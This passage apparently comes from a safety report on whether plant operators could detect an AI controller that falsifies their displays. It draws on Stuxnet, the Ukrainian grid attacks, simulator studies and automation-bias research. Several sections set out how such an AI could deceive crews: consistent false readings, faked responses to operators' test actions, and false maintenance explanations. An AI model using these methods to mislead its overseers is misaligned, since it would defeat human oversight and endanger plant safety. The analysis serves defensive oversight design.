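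Somebody also had to be listening during an attack. According to Albright and colleagues, the software ran a 15-minute attack, waited about 27 days, ran a 50-minute attack and waited another 27 days. The attacks therefore took up 65 minutes in about every 54 days, so a person who walked into the hall at a random moment had about a 1 in 1,200 chance of arriving during one.

Broken centrifuges were the most lasting evidence. One control-room screen showed working centrifuges as green dots and those the protection system had shut off as grey dots. As far as anyone knows, the grey dots were accurate during the speed attack, because Stuxnet no longer interfered with the protection system by then. But the staff could see the damage without suspecting the readings, because the centrifuges were an old, unreliable design and grey dots were so common that they appear in official press photographs from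 2008.

Outsiders could also estimate the losses, because International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visited Natanz regularly. Albright and colleagues used the inspectors' reports to estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Officials close to the agency put normal failures at up to 10 per cent a year. With 8,692 centrifuges installed at the peak, that is up to about 870 a year, or roughly 220 in three months. If the 1,000 failed within about three months, they failed at more than four times the normal rate.

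Nobody has established that Stuxnet broke the centrifuges that failed at Natanz. Albright and colleagues thought it possible that the centrifuges came from a badly made batch, but had trouble seeing why such a batch would take so long to fail. They judged Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, though they could not confirm that Natanz had the type of motor equipment that the software looked for. Langner is more cautious about Stuxnet's effect, because nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers were infected. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the months of heavy losses, although it stayed well below what the design should have achieved.

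They also differ on how destructive each attack was. Albright and colleagues thought the speeds reached in the 15-minute attack might have been enough to guarantee that rotors broke. Langner doubts that the first run destroyed many rotors, since the software went on to a different kind of attack a month later. He believes the attackers kept the damage low to wear the machines out early and make the engineers doubt their own competence.

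The deception may have lasted about three years. An unknown person submitted a copy of the earlier version to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian firm, found the later version in 2010. The three-year estimate is rough because the software may have reached Natanz after 2007 and Iranian staff may have found it before the public did. In November 2010, the head of Iran's atomic agency said that vigilance had stopped the virus before it did harm. Six days later, according to the press report that Albright and colleagues cite, the country's president acknowledged problems with a limited number of centrifuges.

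The software was publicly discovered because of its behaviour on ordinary computers, where the later version spread by itself using techniques that caught the attention of virus researchers. Langner thinks the earlier version might never have been discovered otherwise.

### The Ukrainian power cuts of December 2015

At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, operators at three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine saw their cursors start to move by themselves. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes how the intruders opened circuit breakers at one substation after another and changed passwords to keep the operators out.

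Intruders had been in the Ukrainian power companies' networks for more than six months before the attack, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint report by SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, and E-ISAC, the American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. They used stolen passwords and the companies' own control software to take at least 27 substations offline.

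The attackers also tried to slow the recovery by wiping computers, disabling the devices that carried remote commands to the substations, and cutting the backup power at one control centre. After this, the operators, who had already lost control of the network, could no longer see its state.

Crews had to drive to the substations, find the breakers that had opened and close them by hand. One company restored power to all 80,000 of its affected customers by 18:56, and every customer had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS. The crews did not need the control room's screens, because a person in a substation can see whether a breaker is open.

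Normal operation took much longer to return. Sobczak and Behr report that the worst-affected companies spent months in manual mode because they could not trust their own networks. A year later, part of Kyiv lost power in what the authorities investigated as a possible cyberattack. Engineers again switched to manual operation. They began restoring power within 30 minutes and finished in about an hour, according to IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*.

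This success depended on local conditions. The substations still had Soviet-era manual controls, and the companies had staff who knew where to go. SANS warned that utilities more reliant on automation might not be able to restore much of their network this way. A US official told E&E News that manual control is easier to maintain in one small region than across several states.

### Visible and concealed loss of control

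The Ukrainian operators lost more than the staff at Natanz did. They had no working controls, and eventually no displays, yet their manual backup worked because everybody knew it was needed. The staff at Natanz kept their screens and probably some means of stopping the machines, but the screens showed normal operation, so they saw no reason to use it. A blank display is therefore safer than a false one, provided that people can act without it. The crew at Nine Mile Point likewise knew they had lost their rod display, and they assumed the worst.

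The two attacks had different aims, however, which explains some of the contrast. A blackout is obvious to the people it affects, whereas gradual wear looks much like bad luck. The harm in Ukraine was also easy to reverse, because closing a breaker restores the supply, but nobody can restore a shattered rotor or a melted reactor core. Ukraine is therefore good evidence that people can recover by hand from damage they can see, but much weaker evidence about whether they would act in time to prevent damage they cannot see.

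The attackers also flooded at least one company's call centre with thousands of calls, so customers could not report that they had no power. SANS and E-ISAC first thought the attackers were trying to keep operators from learning how far the blackout extended, but later thought it more likely that the aim was to frustrate customers. In the 2003 blackout, telephone calls had been the operators' best evidence, so an attacker who both falsified screens and jammed telephones would have left operators with very little reliable information.

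### How an AI controller would differ from malware

An AI controller that supplies the displays already has permission to write to them, while malware starts with no authority. The intruders in Ukraine needed months to steal passwords and learn three different control systems, and every step gave defenders a chance to notice them. Langner says that computers infected with Stuxnet contacted the industrial controllers every few seconds for data that no legitimate program would request. He thinks an engineer who examined the traffic would have noticed within hours. An AI controller that falsified a reading might produce no unusual traffic, because it would normally send readings to the screens anyway.

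An AI controller would probably also have broader access than Stuxnet did. Stuxnet's two attacks each targeted one control system, and Langner found no coordination between them. Neither attack could supply a false explanation for a broken centrifuge. An AI that also handled maintenance records could blame the breakages on a bad batch of parts, an explanation that outside experts considered even without false records.

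Stuxnet was inflexible. Langner thinks the pressure attack was fitted so closely to the plant that a change in the number of centrifuges would have made it useless. The attackers lost the ability to adjust the software in August 2010, when Iran blocked its communications. An AI controller would have to keep up with changes in the plant to do its ordinary work. It could also respond to suspicion. An engineer puzzled by the breakages could ask it for an explanation, which was not possible with Stuxnet, and a false answer might end the investigation.

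Owners of an AI controller have advantages that Iran lacked against Stuxnet. They know the AI is there, and they can test it, restrict its connections, decide what it may display and call its supplier for help.

### How far the two cases can be trusted as a guide

The Natanz attack may make it look easier to keep operators deceived than it usually is. Centrifuges there failed so often that Iran kept thousands of spares, and extra failures were hard to tell from the usual ones. If several main coolant pumps failed at a power reactor in one year, the owner and the regulator would want to know why. People also planned and directed both attacks, so the cases show what a determined adversary can do with an operator's information, but not how likely an AI controller is to become such an adversary.

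In other ways, the cases may understate the risk. The attackers at Natanz seem to have limited the damage on purpose, and those in Ukraine did not try to make their activity look normal. Other deceptions may never have been discovered, as could have happened with the more sophisticated half of Stuxnet.

### Official advice on manual operation and AI

Two months after the Ukrainian attack, ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, published *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016). It advised organisations to prepare and practise plans for safely running or shutting down a process after a breach, on the assumption that the control system "is actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". This is close to what a plant would need to assume about an untrustworthy AI controller, and it is more demanding than assuming the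 design defects that nuclear reviewers consider.

The attack also revived interest in older equipment. E&E News reported on a paper by three grid security specialists, Assante, Roxey and Bochman, who wanted to bring back people and non-programmable controls at the most important points of the grid. One of them remembered a man called Fred who used to sleep at a substation and would change a setting when told to. Cris Thomas of the security company Tenable said it was a step backward to pursue manual operation at the expense of better cyberdefences.

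Fred would have been very useful in Ukraine. He would be less useful to a control room with false displays if he only followed instructions, because he would carry out the operators' mistaken orders by hand. He would be an independent check if he also reported what he saw and could question orders that contradicted it.

Voluntary guidance specifically on AI followed in December 2025. Nine agencies from seven countries, led by the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, jointly wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). "Operational technology" means the systems that run physical processes.

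The agencies warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may miss safety information whenever the AI misses it, and may lose the skill, which Ukraine's crews had, to run equipment by hand. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants, partly because the models can invent plausible data. When an AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators know about them, so the agencies recommend limiting such control unless a person is involved in the decision.

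Most of their practical measures would help against an AI that makes mistakes. They vary a good deal in how well they would work against one that falsified the operators' information:

| Measure that the agencies recommend | Value if the AI falsifies what operators see |
|---|---|
| Check the AI's output with human senses or other sensors | High, if the other sensors' readings do not pass through the AI |
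| Return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI performs badly | Depends on whether something other than the AI measures its performance |
| Have the AI document how it reached its decisions | Low, because the explanation comes from the same source |
| Show the AI's performance on the operators' existing screens | Low, if the AI can alter those screens |

Operators at Natanz most needed the first measure. The agencies give vibration, temperature and voltage readings as examples, and an independent vibration sensor might well have detected the rotors changing speed. However, the agencies do not say that the readings must reach the operator by a route the AI cannot alter. They discuss AI that makes mistakes, becomes outdated or is attacked, but not AI that misleads operators in pursuit of its own goal.

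Their advice on network design would limit an AI's reach more. They prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network to the AI without giving the AI a standing connection back in, as Purdue's data diode does. That suits a system that predicts when a pump will need repair. An AI controller has to send commands into the plant, so the advice can't be fully applied to it, but an owner could still let the controller reach the valves without letting it reach the operators' screens.

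## Simulator experiments with missing, wrong and falsified readings

In a simulator, researchers know the plant's true state, choose which readings are wrong, and watch how a crew copes. Several teams have run such experiments with nuclear operators, pilots and air traffic controllers. Participants often noticed that a reading was wrong, but few suspected an attack unless somebody had warned them or the signs were obvious. None of the experiments used false readings that changed in response to what the operators did, as readings from an AI controller could.

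### Two crews at Halden

In 2019, Kaarstad, Nystad and McDonald of Norway's Halden project reported on two professional crews who managed accidents in Halden's pressurised-water reactor simulator. According to the NRC's summary of the study, each crew went through five scenarios. All the instruments worked in one scenario. The other four involved accidents such as a burst steam generator tube and had missing or incorrect indications, two to a medium degree and two to a high degree. The researchers gathered ratings of complexity and crew performance, asked the operators how much they trusted the displays, and interviewed them afterwards. They did not attempt a statistical analysis because there were only two crews.

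The crews noticed the bad indications in most of the scenarios. Typically someone pointed out a suspicious reading to the whole crew, who then checked it against other indicators. Sometimes they operated equipment, such as a valve, that should have changed the reading in a known way. When the reading did not change as expected, they knew something was wrong with it.

The crews that missed a bad indication were either working on parts of the accident that did not involve the failed indicators or concentrating on the details of a procedure. They then had trouble forming an overall picture of the accident. Instrument failures also led crews into the wrong procedures.

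Even when the crews noticed the problem, they needed extra time to work out what was wrong, which would use up part of the time margin that licensing reviewers look for.

The operators trusted the displays less when information was wrong than when it was missing. This reaction is sensible, but it can protect only a crew that has discovered the error, because operators who don't know a reading is false have no reason to trust it less.

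### Checking one reading against another

Comparing readings works because the quantities in a plant are physically linked. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) gives an example from a water-treatment test plant. If an attacker runs a pump that should be off and reports it as off, the flow meter still shows water moving and the levels in the tanks on either side still change, so the attacker has to falsify those three readings too. The false flow then has to fit the readings at the next stage of the plant, and so on. The researchers considered this a significant challenge, mainly because the sensors are spread around the plant. It would be much easier for an AI controller that already supplied all of those readings.

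Acting on the plant is a stronger check than comparing readings, but the result can be ambiguous. The NRC gives the example of an operator who tries to raise the water level in the pressuriser and sees no change on the display. The cause could be a broken pump or valve, or a faulty sensor that fails to register a real rise. A second indication, such as the flow through the valve, would help the operator tell which.

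This check worked at Halden because the failed indicators did not respond to the crew's test. An AI controller that received the operator's command could calculate the expected response and display it, as in the tank example. The test would then make the crew more confident in a false reading. The test is valid only if the action has an effect that the crew can observe on an instrument whose readings the AI cannot alter.

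### Ten crews with stuck level gauges

A larger experiment at Halden included a false reading that conflicted with a procedure. The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) used the experiment to test methods of predicting human error. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) describes the scenarios and some of the results.

In one scenario the steam generators lost all their feedwater. The remaining way to cool the core was "bleed and feed", in which operators start the injection pumps by hand and open the pressuriser's relief valves. The crews were supposed to begin when the level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12 per cent. In the harder version, two of the three level readings stuck slightly above 12 per cent while the true level went to zero, so a crew that followed the rule literally would never have started bleed and feed.

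In both versions, all ten crews with available results had started bleed and feed by 25 minutes after the steam generators ran dry. The researchers still judged the version with the stuck gauges clearly harder, partly because of when crews started bleed and feed. That version also had a weakened pump that tempted crews to try another source of water, so the gauges were not the only difficulty.

This is encouraging evidence that professional crews do not wait indefinitely for a stuck gauge. It is weaker evidence of how often they would fail, because if each crew had a 1 in 5 chance of failing, all ten would still succeed about one time in nine.

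### Normal readings during an accident

Researchers from Sandia and Idaho National Laboratories, two American government laboratories, came closer to simulating deliberate deception. The two main questions in Sandia's *Enhancing Power Plant Safety through Coupling Plant Simulators to Cyber Digital Architecture* (2018) were whether operators could recognise that their indicators were wrong and whether they could still take the right actions to keep the plant safe.

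Adams and colleagues recruited two licensed operators with 60 years of experience between them. One acted as supervisor, choosing procedures and calling out instructions, and the other worked the controls. They completed ten scenarios over three days in Idaho's full-scale simulated control room, which shows the panels on touchscreens.

The researchers used two kinds of accident. In one, two normally closed valves opened over 20 seconds and then locked, letting high-pressure reactor water into a cooling system too weak to hold it. In the other, a relief valve stuck open, as at Three Mile Island. The operators faced each accident once with true indications and twice with indicators that falsely showed normal conditions. Unrelated malfunctions served as distractors. The operators did not learn about the falsification until the end of the study.

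The core had enough cooling in every scenario. According to the published paper, the operators commented on indications that did not respond consistently to their control actions. While talking through their actions afterwards, they mentioned that something was wrong with the indicators in a few of the scenarios, and joked that one "could be a cyber-attack". After the researchers explained the study, the operators said they had wondered about falsified displays a few times and that one scenario had reminded them of Three Mile Island. The paper does not report how many of the four falsified scenarios they recognised, or how quickly.

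Eye tracking showed that the operators looked in the area of the false displays, so they did not simply overlook them. Their ratings of workload and of their own performance did not differ significantly between true and false indications. For the accident with the two valves, they rated the workload higher when the indications were true, probably because it was their first scenario and they were still having trouble finding the right panels.

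The plant's automatic protection also acted, in some cases before the operators did, so the good outcome is not strong evidence that operators can recognize false displays. The false readings evidently did not disable the protection, whereas Stuxnet's pressure attack at Natanz took over both the protection system and the screens. To find out how much the operators contributed, researchers would need to determine what would have happened without the automatic actions.

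On the first day the operators tried to diagnose each fault, but later they just followed the procedures, which they said was closer to their real job. Crews normally diagnose a fault after the plant is stable. Following procedures protects a crew from some misleading readings, because a good procedure works without a complete diagnosis. But the operators said that alarms and key indicators had been crucial to identifying the problem, and the supervisor chose procedures to suit the apparent plant conditions. For later work, Adams and colleagues planned to try to mislead operators into choosing the wrong procedure.

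Two people also had to do the work of a normal crew of about five, and a full crew might have noticed more. The two operators had no colleague out in the plant to ask, and the simulator lacked some alarm panels from other buildings.

### Looking for a fault before an attack

*The operator's role in cybersecurity* (Nystad, 2023) describes interviews with 20 operators and operations managers from four crews in the United States and Sweden. They said they would investigate abnormal indications and would usually assume a technical failure first. Some would become suspicious if several unrelated systems failed or a mouse pointer moved by itself. A pointer moving by itself is a sign of attacks like the one in Ukraine, but an AI controller would have no need to move it.

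Nystad also reports a simulator study in which eight nuclear operators, working alone, each handled four scenarios whose faults could have had either a technical or a malicious cause. They were warned of a possible cyber incident before the last two scenarios. Three operators raised concerns about cybersecurity, four times in total and always after the warning. The warning made no significant difference to the operators' workload, confidence or understanding of the situation.

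Even after a warning, operators raised the possibility of an attack in only 4 of 16 runs. This may not matter much if they handle the fault correctly anyway, but it matters more if the suspected cause determines which other readings they believe. An operator who blames a single broken sensor will keep trusting the rest of the display, while one who suspects deception has a reason to distrust everything from the same source.

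Five Norwegian air traffic controllers behaved similarly in an online exercise that Nystad describes. The false data became more obvious with each scenario. At first one aircraft showed inaccurate data, and then three showed clearly wrong altitudes. In the last scenario, aircraft jumped back to earlier positions, a duplicate appeared, and finally the screen showed a message and picture from the intruders. The controllers did not suspect an attack until then. Once they did, they understood that somebody meant harm and tried to enable the aircraft to land on their own.

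### Pilots with a false navigation signal

In the best-controlled of these experiments, *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018) recruited 22 pilots to fly an approach to Munich by hand in a simulator, and had usable flight results for 21. The pilots believed the study was about cockpit design.

The approach required a turn 3.8 nautical miles before a radio beacon. An instrument needle points towards the beacon and swings round when the aircraft passes over it. For about half of the pilots, the researchers made the needle swing when the aircraft was still eight miles away, as though it had passed the beacon. A pilot who turned before the 3.8-mile point failed. Pilots could check their position with other beacons or by flying below the clouds and looking.

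Every pilot flew the approach once with a warning and once without. In the warning, an air traffic controller said that the aircraft might be under a cyberattack and that no further radio contact was allowed.

| Condition | Approaches | Turned too early |
|---|---|---|
| False signal, no warning | 10 | 6 |
| False signal, with warning | 10 | 3 |
| True signal, with warning | 11 | 3 |
| True signal, no warning | 11 | 0 |

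The false signal made pilots fail more often, in 9 of 20 approaches against 3 of 22 without it. The pilots who received it had on average more than six times as much flying experience as the others, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the difference. The failure rate does not generalize beyond this experiment, because the researchers designed the false signal to make about half of the pilots fail.

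Six pilots failed with a warning and six without, so warnings made no difference overall. In the table, warnings seem to have helped when the attack was real and done harm when it was not, though the groups are too small to establish either effect. This pattern matters for any plan to train operators to be suspicious, because an adversary who could send false warnings might disrupt a crew without changing any instrument.

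The pilots' eye movements suggest how this could happen. In the 25 seconds after the false signal began, pilots without a warning spent 35 per cent of their glance time on the basic flying instruments, compared with 60 per cent for pilots whose signal was true. A false warning alone reduced the figure to 39 per cent. Pilots who were trying to work out what was wrong spent less time watching speed, altitude and attitude. Among pilots without a warning, those with the false signal also reported about twice the workload of the others and less trust in the aircraft's systems.

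In a nuclear control room, one crew member can investigate the readings while another watches the plant. The pilots in the simulator had to investigate the readings and monitor the aircraft while flying by hand.

### Training people to expect false data

In *Fake Aircraft, Real Threats*, Hagl, Boonsong and colleagues (2026) tested whether training helped eight experienced Swedish air traffic controllers detect simulated attacks. Each controller had a practice session and then two 25-minute test sessions, with an animated lesson between the tests on how the attacks would look. In the test sessions, the simulator generated six kinds of suspicious behaviour at random, including wrong altitudes and speeds, aircraft that stopped in mid-air, and duplicates of real aircraft.

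Seven of the eight scored better in the second session, and the average rose from −391 to −199 points. The experiment had no comparison group without the lesson, so the improvement could have come from practice alone.

Every controller's score was negative in both sessions, but they did not necessarily miss most of the attacks. The scoring gave little credit for finding easy attacks and deducted the most for missing them, so even a group that did fairly well could have a negative average. Each missed attack lost a controller at most 100 points, and the final score was an average per attack. If the scoring worked as described, an average of −391 means that the controllers also made about three or more wrong reports for every attack. They may have named the wrong kind of attack or reported a genuine aircraft as false, and the second mistake could be dangerous in real traffic.

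The controllers rated their situation awareness above 4 out of 6 in both sessions, but they were much less sure that they had identified the malicious aircraft correctly. Self-ratings of awareness are therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether people notice false data. The task may have been harder than usual because the controllers had to type their instructions and were handling traffic at Venice, not in their own airspace. One controller said that the equipment they use at work helped to distinguish a pilot's mistake from an attack.

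### Displays that combine many sensors

Whether people notice a bad reading also depends on how the display presents it. In a study for the NRC in the early 1990s, Moray and colleagues tested a graphic that combined 35 sensor readings from a nuclear plant. A curve linked the readings, and its shape showed how well the cycle of water and steam that drives the turbine was working. The researchers compared the graphic with ordinary gauges, and with gauges plus a plot of pressure against temperature.

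Undergraduates, graduate students and professional operators watched nine recorded disturbances on a desktop computer. All three groups were better at detecting and diagnosing faults with the combined graphic. In two of the recordings, however, the plant was normal and an instrument had failed. A pressure reading dropped to zero in one, and a level reading drifted to zero in the other. A single failed sensor out of 35 distorted the graphic's curve so badly that it was very hard to interpret. With ordinary gauges, the other 34 readings remained usable. Moray and colleagues observed this but did not measure how much it harmed performance.

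A distorted curve shows that something is wrong, which may help against a clumsy attacker who changes one reading. But an AI controller that could write all 35 values could make the curve look normal during an accident, and the operators would no longer have the separate readings in which they might have spotted a small inconsistency.

St-Cyr and Vicente studied sensor noise, the random scatter in readings, in three experiments with 20 students each. The students controlled a simulated system of two heated water tanks, using either a plain diagram or a graphic that showed relationships between readings. When noise increased in all the sensors, they took longer to bring the system to a steady state, and the effect was generally worse for those with the graphic. When only some of the sensors became noisier, the students with the diagram were unaffected, but those with the graphic did worse.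 Random noise differs from deliberate falsification, so these results mainly show that a display that works very well with good data can work poorly with bad data. The NRC does not recommend giving up such graphics, because many studies have found that they help operators, especially in events nobody has planned for.

### Measured and derived values

When a value is derived from a bad sensor's reading, the two can look like separate readings that agree. Reising and Sanderson illustrated this with a simple tank, and the numbers in the earlier tank example show it too.

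Suppose 0.03 m³ of water enters and leaves a tank each second, so the true level is steady. The level sensor then starts to drift and shows a rise of 0.6 metres a minute. If the plant has no inflow meter, the computer calculates the inflow from the outflow and the apparent change in level.

| Quantity | True value | Display with calculated inflow | Display with measured inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
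| Level | Steady | Rising 0.6 m a minute (false) | Rising 0.6 m a minute (false) |
| Inflow (m³/s) | 0.03 | 0.05 (false) | 0.03 (true) |
| Outflow (m³/s) | 0.03 | 0.03 (true) | 0.03 (true) |
| What the operator would conclude | | Too much water is entering | One of the readings is wrong |

When the inflow is calculated, the readings on the display are consistent with each other. An operator who believed them would reduce the inflow and start to empty a tank that had been in balance. If the inflow is measured instead, an operator with the same faulty sensor can see that the level should not be rising.

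Reising and Sanderson tested the effect on 44 students who ran a simulated pasteurising plant. The students used either a conventional piping diagram or an "ecological" display, designed to show how the quantities in the process should relate to each other. Each display had either a full set of sensors or a minimum set with calculated values filling the gaps, and 11 students used each of the four combinations. All the students had to diagnose faults in the process and in the sensors.

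| Display | Full set of sensors | Minimum set of sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Best of the four groups | Worst of the four groups, below 50 per cent correct |
| Piping diagram | Below 50 per cent correct | Below 50 per cent correct |

The students needed both extra sensors and a display that made contradictions easy to see. Those with extra sensors and the piping diagram still got fewer than half of the diagnoses right. With the minimum set of sensors, some errors were probably unavoidable, because a drifting sensor can look exactly like a real change in the process.

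The NRC suggests that displays should distinguish measured values from derived ones. It notes that this will become harder as digital plants produce more data, and that much of the safety-critical information on digital displays is already derived. Labels would help an operator avoid counting one sensor twice. For example, if seven out of ten readings are calculated from the other three, the operator has at most three independent pieces of evidence. But labels would not protect against an AI controller that could alter the measured values as well as the derived ones, or change the labels.

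### What an experiment on an adaptive deceiver would need

The experiments can show some of the ways people catch or miss false readings, but they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate for a safety analysis. Few of the studies with professionals had more than about 20 participants. The study with 14 crews was unusually large, and its crews varied widely in how they handled the same events. Even if crews missed half of all false readings, two crews would both catch a given one a quarter of the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that crews miss fewer than 1 in 100, researchers would need about 300 independent trials without a miss.

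The display experiments had more participants per comparison, but most were students with little training who ran very simple systems. Professional operators know their plant much better and have many more readings to compare. But they have also learned to trust their instruments, so it is hard to predict whether they would do better or worse than the students.

A bigger problem is that the experimenters set the false readings in advance. The needle swung at the same point for every pilot who was given the false signal. The Halden crews could expose a bad indicator by moving a valve, and the operators in Idaho noticed displays that did not fit their own actions. A deceiver that watched the operators could have removed both clues by adjusting the readings to match their actions.

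Researchers could build such a deceiver from two copies of a plant simulator. One copy would run the accident, and the other would run a plant without the accident and supply the displays. Both would receive the operators' commands, so when the crew opened a valve, the displays would show a healthy plant's response. A person or an AI model could adjust the false displays as the crew became suspicious, for example by inventing a sensor fault to explain a discrepancy.

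The experiment would have to define which readings the deceiver could alter, and then vary them. In one condition the deceiver could alter everything the crew saw, and in another the crew would also have a few instruments that it could not alter. Crews would need their normal staffing, including a colleague in the plant whom they could telephone. Otherwise the researchers would underestimate what a real crew can find out.

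The comparison groups should differ only in the information they receive. The study with 14 crews did this on a small scale. A relief valve stayed partly open in both groups, but half the crews saw an indicator that showed it open and the other half saw one that showed it closed. To study an adaptive deceiver, it would be useful to compare true readings, missing readings, false readings fixed in advance, and false readings that adapt. Some scenarios should have nothing wrong with the plant or the displays, to show how often suspicious crews intervene needlessly. Others should use a false display to provoke a harmful action.

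The main result should be whether the crew took the right action before the plant suffered harm, with automatic protection recorded separately. It would also be useful to record when somebody first voiced a doubt, since the Halden crews needed time to get from a doubt to a diagnosis.

Such an experiment would be expensive because it would need many crews. If crews failed 10 per cent of the time with one kind of display and 50 per cent with another, researchers would need about 20 crews in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, or 80 crews for four groups. Using the same crews repeatedly would reduce the number, but a crew that had discovered false readings would start the next scenario with a suspicion that operators in a real plant would not have.

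## Experiments with automated procedures and advice

Even when every reading is true, operators can misjudge a plant if they rely on a machine that misinterprets the readings. Most experiments on this have used pilots, medical staff or students, and very few have used nuclear operators. In these experiments, the machine's advice was wrong because the experimenters planned it or the software made a mistake, not because an AI was pursuing its own goal.

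### Two errors and a simple experiment

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the automated system gave no warning, as could easily have happened at Salem while the alarm panel was frozen. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. For example, an operator might stop a working pump because an adviser wrongly diagnosed a fault.

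Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on both errors in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that 80 students flew a basic flight simulator, half with a computer aid and half with instruments alone. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

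The students used a joystick to follow a moving target. While doing this, they also had to press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or when they passed certain points on a map. There were 100 events over eight short flights. The aid announced most of them and recommended a response, but it missed six and gave a wrong recommendation for another six. The researchers had told the students that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was sometimes wrong.

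| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong prompt | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 (implied by the totals) |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid raised the average score by five events in 100. But students who had the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3 per cent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed about 65 per cent of its wrong recommendations.

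Overestimating the aid cannot explain this, because the students thought it announced about 81 per cent of events when it actually announced 94 per cent. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

The table also gives a rough idea of how reliable an aid has to be to help. Students gained about 0.13 correct responses from each right prompt and lost about 0.52 on average from each missing or wrong one. These gains and losses balance when the aid fails on about one event in five. This assumes that students would rely on a worse aid just as much, which they probably wouldn't.

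An aid that fails less often than that is worth having if the aim is good average performance. A backup, however, has to catch the events the aid fails to announce, and students with the aid were about 14 times as likely to miss those events as students without it.

Professional pilots made mistakes similar to those of students in laboratory experiments, who have little at stake. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, then said on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

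### Second people, warnings and attention

Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on the same kind of task to test whether a second person would catch what the first one missed. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind, and adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation did not help.

Training made students a little less likely to follow the aid's wrong recommendations. Those who had learned about both kinds of error, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.8 for those who had only learned that they could check the aid. Neither this training nor an instruction that they must verify everything reduced the number of events they missed when the aid did not alert them.

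In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey similarly found automation bias in beginners and experts, and in individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. They found complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, mainly when people had other tasks competing for their attention. In their account, both problems depend heavily on where people direct their attention.

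In another study, Skitka asked 61 students to imagine supervising a nuclear plant where the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating. The description gave both sources equal prominence and stated how reliable each was. Overall, the students showed no preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the flight simulator often failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking and deciding to believe the aid. Putting an independent reading beside the advice might therefore help.

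The imaginary supervisors did have a different bias, which was to follow whichever source called for a shutdown, especially if failing to act could release radioactivity. Shutting down is usually the safe choice, but this bias means a false warning can cause a needless shutdown. The supervisors made their choices in writing and had no other work to do, so a busy crew might behave differently.

### Recent evidence from medicine

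Most of the newer evidence comes from medicine, where AI advice is already common. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews this evidence for nuclear safety specialists. In a large randomised study across 13 American states, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI also explained its advice, accuracy was 9.1 points below the unaided level, which was not a statistically significant improvement over biased advice without an explanation.

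AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases. They rated their concern about each patient, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the risk of an emergency. The researchers measured how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96 to 120 per cent worse. A fall of 100 per cent would mean that the ratings did not separate the two groups at all.

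The AI did badly on some cases that participants found easy without its help. Its misleading predictions made them misjudge those cases too. Adding notes that highlighted relevant data did not significantly change the results.

These studies qualify the older findings. Stein reports that experts are generally less vulnerable than novices, and that pilots benefit more from experiencing deliberate failures of the automation than from warnings that it might fail. People also make fewer errors when they feel personally accountable for the result. None of these factors removes the problem. Most participants in the nursing experiment were students.

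### What a computer-based procedure takes over

In an emergency, a nuclear crew relies mainly on its procedures for advice. With paper procedures, a supervisor typically reads each step aloud while two operators at the panels report readings and work the controls. A step might be, "If the level in any steam generator is below 20 per cent, start auxiliary feedwater. If not, go to step 9." A computer can take over each part of this work.

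1. **Choosing the procedure.** The supervisor compares the alarms and readings with the conditions for entering each procedure. A computer can make the comparison and suggest one, or open it.
2. **Getting the reading.** An operator finds the level gauges and reads them out. The computer retrieves the values itself.
3. **Evaluating the step.** The supervisor compares each value with 20 per cent and works out what "any" and "if not" require. The computer displays the result, perhaps as a tick or a cross.
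4. **Keeping track.** The supervisor marks the place and remembers instructions that still apply, such as one to go back if the pressure falls. The computer monitors these conditions continuously.
5. **Acting.** An operator starts the pump. In some systems the computer can start it once the supervisor approves.
6. **Checking the result.** An operator confirms that water is flowing. The computer can do this too, and move on to the next step.

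Computers are better than people at several of these jobs, particularly at remembering an instruction from ten pages earlier. They also let one person do work that used to take three. But when an operator reads a level aloud, at least two people have thought about it, and any of them may object that it looks odd. If the computer does steps 2 and 3, the supervisor may see only a conclusion.

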